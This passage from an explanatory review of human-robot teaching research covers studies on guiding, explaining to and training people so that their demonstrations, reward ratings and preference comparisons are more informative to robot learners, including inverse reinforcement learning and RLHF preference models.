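| 3: both goals are worth the same | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 23% | 11% | 3.5% | 62% |
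| 4: the diamond is worth more | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 39% | 24% | 2.7% | 41% |

"Candidates left" is the average share of possible reward weights that the demonstrations did not rule out. The last column compares the improvement with the gap between unguided people and the algorithm. In total, 5 of the 40 unguided people and 17 of the 40 guided people taught optimally. With such small groups, the difference in candidates left was significant only in task 2 (p < 0.05), although it was close to significant in tasks 3 and 4. Cakmak and Lopes write that the significant difference was in task 3, but their figures indicate task 2.

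In task 2, the advice seems to have worked completely for four of the ten guided people and barely at all for the other six. The four found the best starting square, which leaves almost no candidates. Since the group average was 30%, the other six must have left about 50% of the candidates on average, hardly less than people without guidance, though three of them did choose a path through the junction that mattered.

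Some people assumed the longest path would be the most informative, but a long path with no serious alternative teaches an IRL learner little. Others started too close to the goal, tried to include obstacles or stopped after too few demonstrations.

Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, tested this kind of teaching guidance in three other domains. The learners were classifiers, which sort examples into two categories and do not infer a reward function. The experiments are still useful here because they compare different ways of writing the guidance.

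| Domain | What the guidance told people | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon faces | Four steps to follow in order | Accuracy of 82%, against 39% without guidance |
| Cartoon faces | Make positive examples varied, and negative ones almost right | Better than no guidance, worse than the steps |
| Photographs of polar bears and other animals | Vary the examples, and choose ones that are easy to confuse | Better after five examples, no different by the end |
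| Letters drawn with a mouse | Vary the examples, and choose borderline cases | Higher accuracy at the end |

The first experiment had 160 participants, half of them guided. One concept was an "angry face", which meant raised outer brows and a downturned mouth, whatever the other features were. The guided group first showed the learner one angry face. They then showed the same face with every irrelevant feature reversed, which proved in a single example that none of those features mattered. After that they showed faces that were each wrong in just one relevant feature. If r features matter and at least one doesn't, the shortest complete lesson has r + 2 examples, so four are enough for the angry face. The accuracies in the table are for learners that had seen as many examples as the shortest lesson contains.

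Of the 80 people given steps to follow, 17 taught optimally, compared with only 1 of the 80 unguided people. Yet 57 of the guided people reported no problems, which means that many made mistakes without noticing. Those who had trouble mostly lost track of which features they had already switched. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the person give the first two examples, which people found easy, and that the learner then change one feature at a time and ask about each result.

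The general advice applies to many more learners than the steps do, but people who got it for the faces complained that they didn't know how many examples to give or when to stop. Cakmak and Lopes's guidance for IRL also lacks this information, which may be why some people in tasks 3 and 4 stopped too soon.

Without guidance, people tended to teach the classifiers as they might teach a person, starting with typical examples and changing one thing at a time. Guidance corrected some of this, but it couldn't make people compare examples by the same features as the learner. In the photograph task, guided people often picked a certain panda as an animal easily confused with a polar bear, but the learner compared only colours, and by colour the panda wasn't a borderline case. Someone in the yard could likewise give a careful demonstration on loose gravel when the robot's sensors can't distinguish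 gravel from paving.

### Showing people what the robot hasn't learned

Guidance leaves the teacher to work out what this particular robot doesn't know yet. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot looks for the gap itself, using a version of the Boltzmann model with a separate rationality parameter for each feature:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)), summing over the features i

Here φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the path τ, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. Someone who doesn't mind gravel has θᵢ = 0, and someone who minds it but wasn't thinking about it has βᵢ = 0. The product is zero in both cases, so their demonstrations look the same, and the amount of gravel varies a lot from one walk to the next. The robot looks for features that vary this much, uses a language model to discard those that people wouldn't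 normally care about, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on the rest. In simulations, this usually recovered the reward function from fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random features did.

The 2026 user study tested only the request. Twelve people guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug across a table. They all knew that it should keep the mug upright, stay low, and keep away from a laptop and from people. The robot already had some demonstrations that neglected either the laptop or the people. For each of these two features, every participant gave three more demonstrations with no guidance, three after watching the robot's own attempt, and three after the experimenter read out which feature the robot was uncertain about. This explanation always named the right feature, so the study doesn't show how well the robot's detection works with real people.

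| Before the new demonstrations | Change in the reward of the paths the robot then chose |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| The robot's own attempt | −0.016 |
| An explanation | +0.021 |
| An explanation, but the robot learns from the demonstrations in the ordinary way | −0.017 |

A change of 1 would be the whole range of rewards among the test paths, so these effects are small. In the first three rows, only the explanation led to an improvement, but the last row suggests that this came from how the robot used the demonstrations rather than from better demonstrations. After an explanation, the robot assumed that people were concentrating on the named feature, and relied on the new demonstrations mainly for that feature. Without this adjustment, demonstrations given after an explanation were as unhelpful as the others. When the researchers applied the same adjustment in all three conditions,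 the differences between conditions were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.18).

The explanation is still worth giving, because a robot has no good reason to assume people are concentrating on a feature unless it has asked them to. But most of the measured benefit came from the robot's better model of its teacher, and the study doesn't show that the demonstrations themselves were more informative.

After the explanation, people mostly reported emphasising the feature it named, and they became less careful about the others. But the explanation didn't specify what the robot needed to see, and people understood it in two ways. When they heard that the robot was uncertain about the laptop, some moved the arm closer to the laptop to show a safe working distance, while others kept the arm as far away as they could.

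Watching the robot's attempt was less effective at directing attention, and people often misidentified what was missing. Even so, five of the twelve preferred this condition, five preferred the explanation and two preferred no guidance. Participants reported about the same workload in all three. Any pedagogic demonstration takes extra thought, and one person who liked having no guidance said that knowing what confused the robot meant having to think harder about how to correct it.

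A robot that appears to be learning can also mislead its teacher. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 earlier papers and presents no new data. In some of the reviewed studies, people exaggerated their demonstrations and changed their timing for robots that were only following a script.

### Training people until they can teach unaided

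Guidance and explanations have to be provided every time someone teaches, so training would be more useful if people could keep the skill and apply it to new tasks. A series of studies has tried this with simple robot movements. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), 32 novices learned using a score for the quality of their demonstrations, and the error in what the robot learned fell by up to 66.5%. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024) reported an average improvement of 79% after training, and 64% on skills that the training hadn't covered.

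*Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) reports the largest gains. Its 20 novices wore a headset and moved real objects by hand, keeping their fingertips lined up with a virtual gripper. Ten practised with three visual cues: a tube in the air that marked the path, coloured surfaces that showed where to grip, and a bar that turned red when they moved too fast. The other ten gave the same 90 practice demonstrations without the cues. The researchers then removed the cues and asked everyone for 30 new demonstrations of each task. For each person and task, they trained a separate policy and ran it ten times on a real robot arm.

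| Task | Robot success, cue-trained teachers | Robot success, other teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a prism, before practice | 14% | 17% |
| Lifting a prism, after practice | 75% | 15% |
| Lifting a cube, before practice | 22% | 22% |
| Lifting a cube, after practice | 91% | 25% |
| Placing two objects in a bowl in order | 55% | 0% |
| Two months later: reaching past an obstacle | 48.5% | 24.5% |
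| Two months later: picking up five kinds of fruit | 84.6% | 45.6% |

After practice, the cue-trained group's advantage averaged 63 percentage points across the two lifting tasks and was 55 points on the longer one. They had practised only with the prism, so what they learned also worked for other objects. The other group practised without the cues, and their robots were no better at lifting the prism after 90 more demonstrations. Another ten novices got live warnings about problems such as speed and collisions while they recorded their demonstrations, and their robots succeeded about as rarely as the untrained group's. That comparison doesn't show that training beats live help in general, because the warnings and the training cues covered different things.

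Two months later, the participants returned and taught new tasks without a refresher. The robots learned each task from scratch, so the lasting advantage must have come from the teachers. It was smaller on the obstacle and fruit tasks than on the cube task, but because the tasks differed, the figures don't show how much of the teachers' skill had faded.

These people learned to give demonstrations that are easier to learn from, rather than deliberately suboptimal ones. The cues taught them to move the same way every time, which suits this robot because it learned to reproduce movements and never inferred a reward function. The same training would be poor for someone teaching an IRL learner, because 30 identical walks round the lawn rule out no more reward functions than one walk does if the person makes no mistakes. But the procedure could be reused. The researchers tested in simulation which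 kind of demonstration their robot learned from best, designed cues that taught people to give it, and then removed the cues. For an IRL learner, the same steps might lead to training people to start near a break-even point.

Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, came closer to training people to communicate a reward function, although their 20 novices gave ratings instead of demonstrations. Participants saw the position of a robot's gripper and a movement it might make, and used a slider to say how much reward this deserved. For the task of reaching a target, the correct answer was

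reward = −0.01 × (distance² + movement²)

with both lengths in millimetres. A 30 mm movement made 50 mm from the target therefore earns −0.01 × (2,500 + 900) = −34. The direction makes no difference, so a movement away from the target earns as much as one towards it. This is counterintuitive, but the learning algorithm works out the later consequences of each movement for itself. During training, half the participants saw a second bar with the correct value next to their own.

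After training, their ratings were 83% closer to the correct ones, and the error in the robot's path fell by 89%. The untrained group didn't improve significantly. On a second task, reaching a line instead of a point, the trained group's ratings became 64% closer. The robot's path error fell by 70%, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Sun and colleagues suggest that path error was an insensitive measure for this task, because many ways of reaching a line earn the same reward.

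They also compared ratings with demonstrations by training ten more people to show the robot the right movements. Robots taught by demonstration followed the correct path more closely for the first 2.8 seconds on the point task and 0.7 seconds on the line task. After that, robots taught by ratings did better.

### Training people to fit the learner's assumptions

Most work on misspecification tries to make the learner's model fit people better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people fit the model. In their experiments, people compared pairs of short clips from a delivery game, and an algorithm inferred the reward function from their choices. To do that, the algorithm has to assume some rule by which people compare clips. One possibility is an outcome rule, which adds up the reward inside each clip.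 Another is a decision rule, which asks how far each clip's moves fall short of the best possible ones. (The paper calls this shortfall regret, but it is the loss in the clip, not a robot's loss from acting on a wrong reward function.)

Suppose the best possible total from the start is 41. In clip A, the van earns −3 but ends up where it can still earn 44, so it has lost nothing. In clip B, it collects two coins and earns −1, but ends up where it can earn only 40 more, so it has lost 2. Under either rule, the model turns the difference of 2 into a probability:

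1 / (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 88%

A person following the outcome rule therefore prefers B 88% of the time, while a person following the decision rule prefers A 88% of the time. An algorithm that assumes the wrong rule would misinterpret most of these choices.

| What the researchers did | Outcome rule | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figure for each clip | Choices moved towards the rule | Choices moved towards the rule |
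| Trained people to work it out | Choices moved towards the rule | Choices moved towards the rule |
| Trained people in one game and tested them in another | Choices moved towards the rule | No clear change |
| Changed only the wording of the question | Small move towards the rule | No significant change |

Displaying the figure requires the true reward function, so unlike training, it can't be used in practice. Ten people in each group learned to calculate one of the figures and practised using it with feedback. The decision rule didn't carry over to a new game, perhaps because it is tiring to calculate, but people were already fairly close to it without training. The last experiment used the question "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for one rule and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for the other. When the game included chance, neither of the questions tested had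 a significant effect on the rule it was meant to encourage.

Better conformity usually led to better reward functions, but not always. The group trained on the outcome rule followed it closely, yet the algorithm learned less from their choices than from an untrained group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to an ambiguity in the rule. If two clips have the same number of steps, adding 1 to the reward of every step raises both totals equally, so comparing the clips can't reveal the change. Over a whole delivery, however, the change can make a longer trip more attractive than a short one.

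Many participants also failed the checks on whether they understood the game, so the analysis excluded 19 of 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the wording experiment. Of the 19, only one was in the group that learned the decision rule, compared with nine in each of the other groups. The results therefore describe people who understood the task well, and the groups may have differed in more than their training.

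The experiments show that people can learn to express a known reward function according to a rule that a learner assumes. The outcome rule is a kind of short-sightedness, since it ignores everything after the clip ends. This gives some support to Chan and colleagues' proposal that people could adopt a useful bias on request. But the participants only judged three-step clips they were shown. To demonstrate short-sightedly, they would have to find their own path, resist looking further ahead at every step and accept a worse result. The training also didn't teach them to make mistakes at the rates that a Boltzmann learner assumes.

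Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting several sets of answers under different rules. Answers that judge outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while answers that judge decisions show that buying the ticket was a poor choice. A person could give one ordinary demonstration and one short-sighted one, as long as the robot was told which was which.

### Whether training changes the answer

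A robot that infers rewards is supposed to infer what a person wants, and coaching the person might change the result. The risk depends on the kind of coaching. It was low in Cakmak and Lopes's study because the guidance affected only where people started their demonstrations, and the software then drew a path that was optimal for the stated reward function.

The risk is greater when a robot names a feature. Someone who doesn't care how close the arm gets to a laptop might keep the arm away just because the robot mentioned the laptop, and the robot would then rely heavily on those demonstrations to learn about that feature. The 2026 study couldn't have revealed this problem, because everyone knew from the start that the laptop mattered. *Robots That Know What to Ask* proposes that the robot first ask whether the person cares about the feature.

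Sun and colleagues trained people to match a reward function the researchers had chosen. A participant who thought that moving away from the target should earn less had to learn to ignore that opinion. This is harmless if people later use the skill to express their own rewards, but the second task used a similar formula, so someone who had memorised the pattern could have improved on that task without getting better at expressing what they wanted.

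Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they don't aim to change anyone's reward function, only how people use it to choose between clips. They also point out that any way of asking may influence the answer. They cite earlier research in which people changed their judgements when they believed an AI system would learn from them, and in their own experiments the wording of a question alone sometimes shifted people's choices. If every way of asking has some influence, it makes sense to choose one that matches the learner's assumptions.

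Their experiments support only part of this reply. They show that the same reward function can lead to different choices depending on how people learned to compare clips. But that reward function was the scoring system of a game participants had just learned, so they had few preferences of their own for the training to change. To test whether training changes what people want, researchers would have to compare choices made before and after it, where the results matter to the participants, such as how a robot behaves in their own kitchen.
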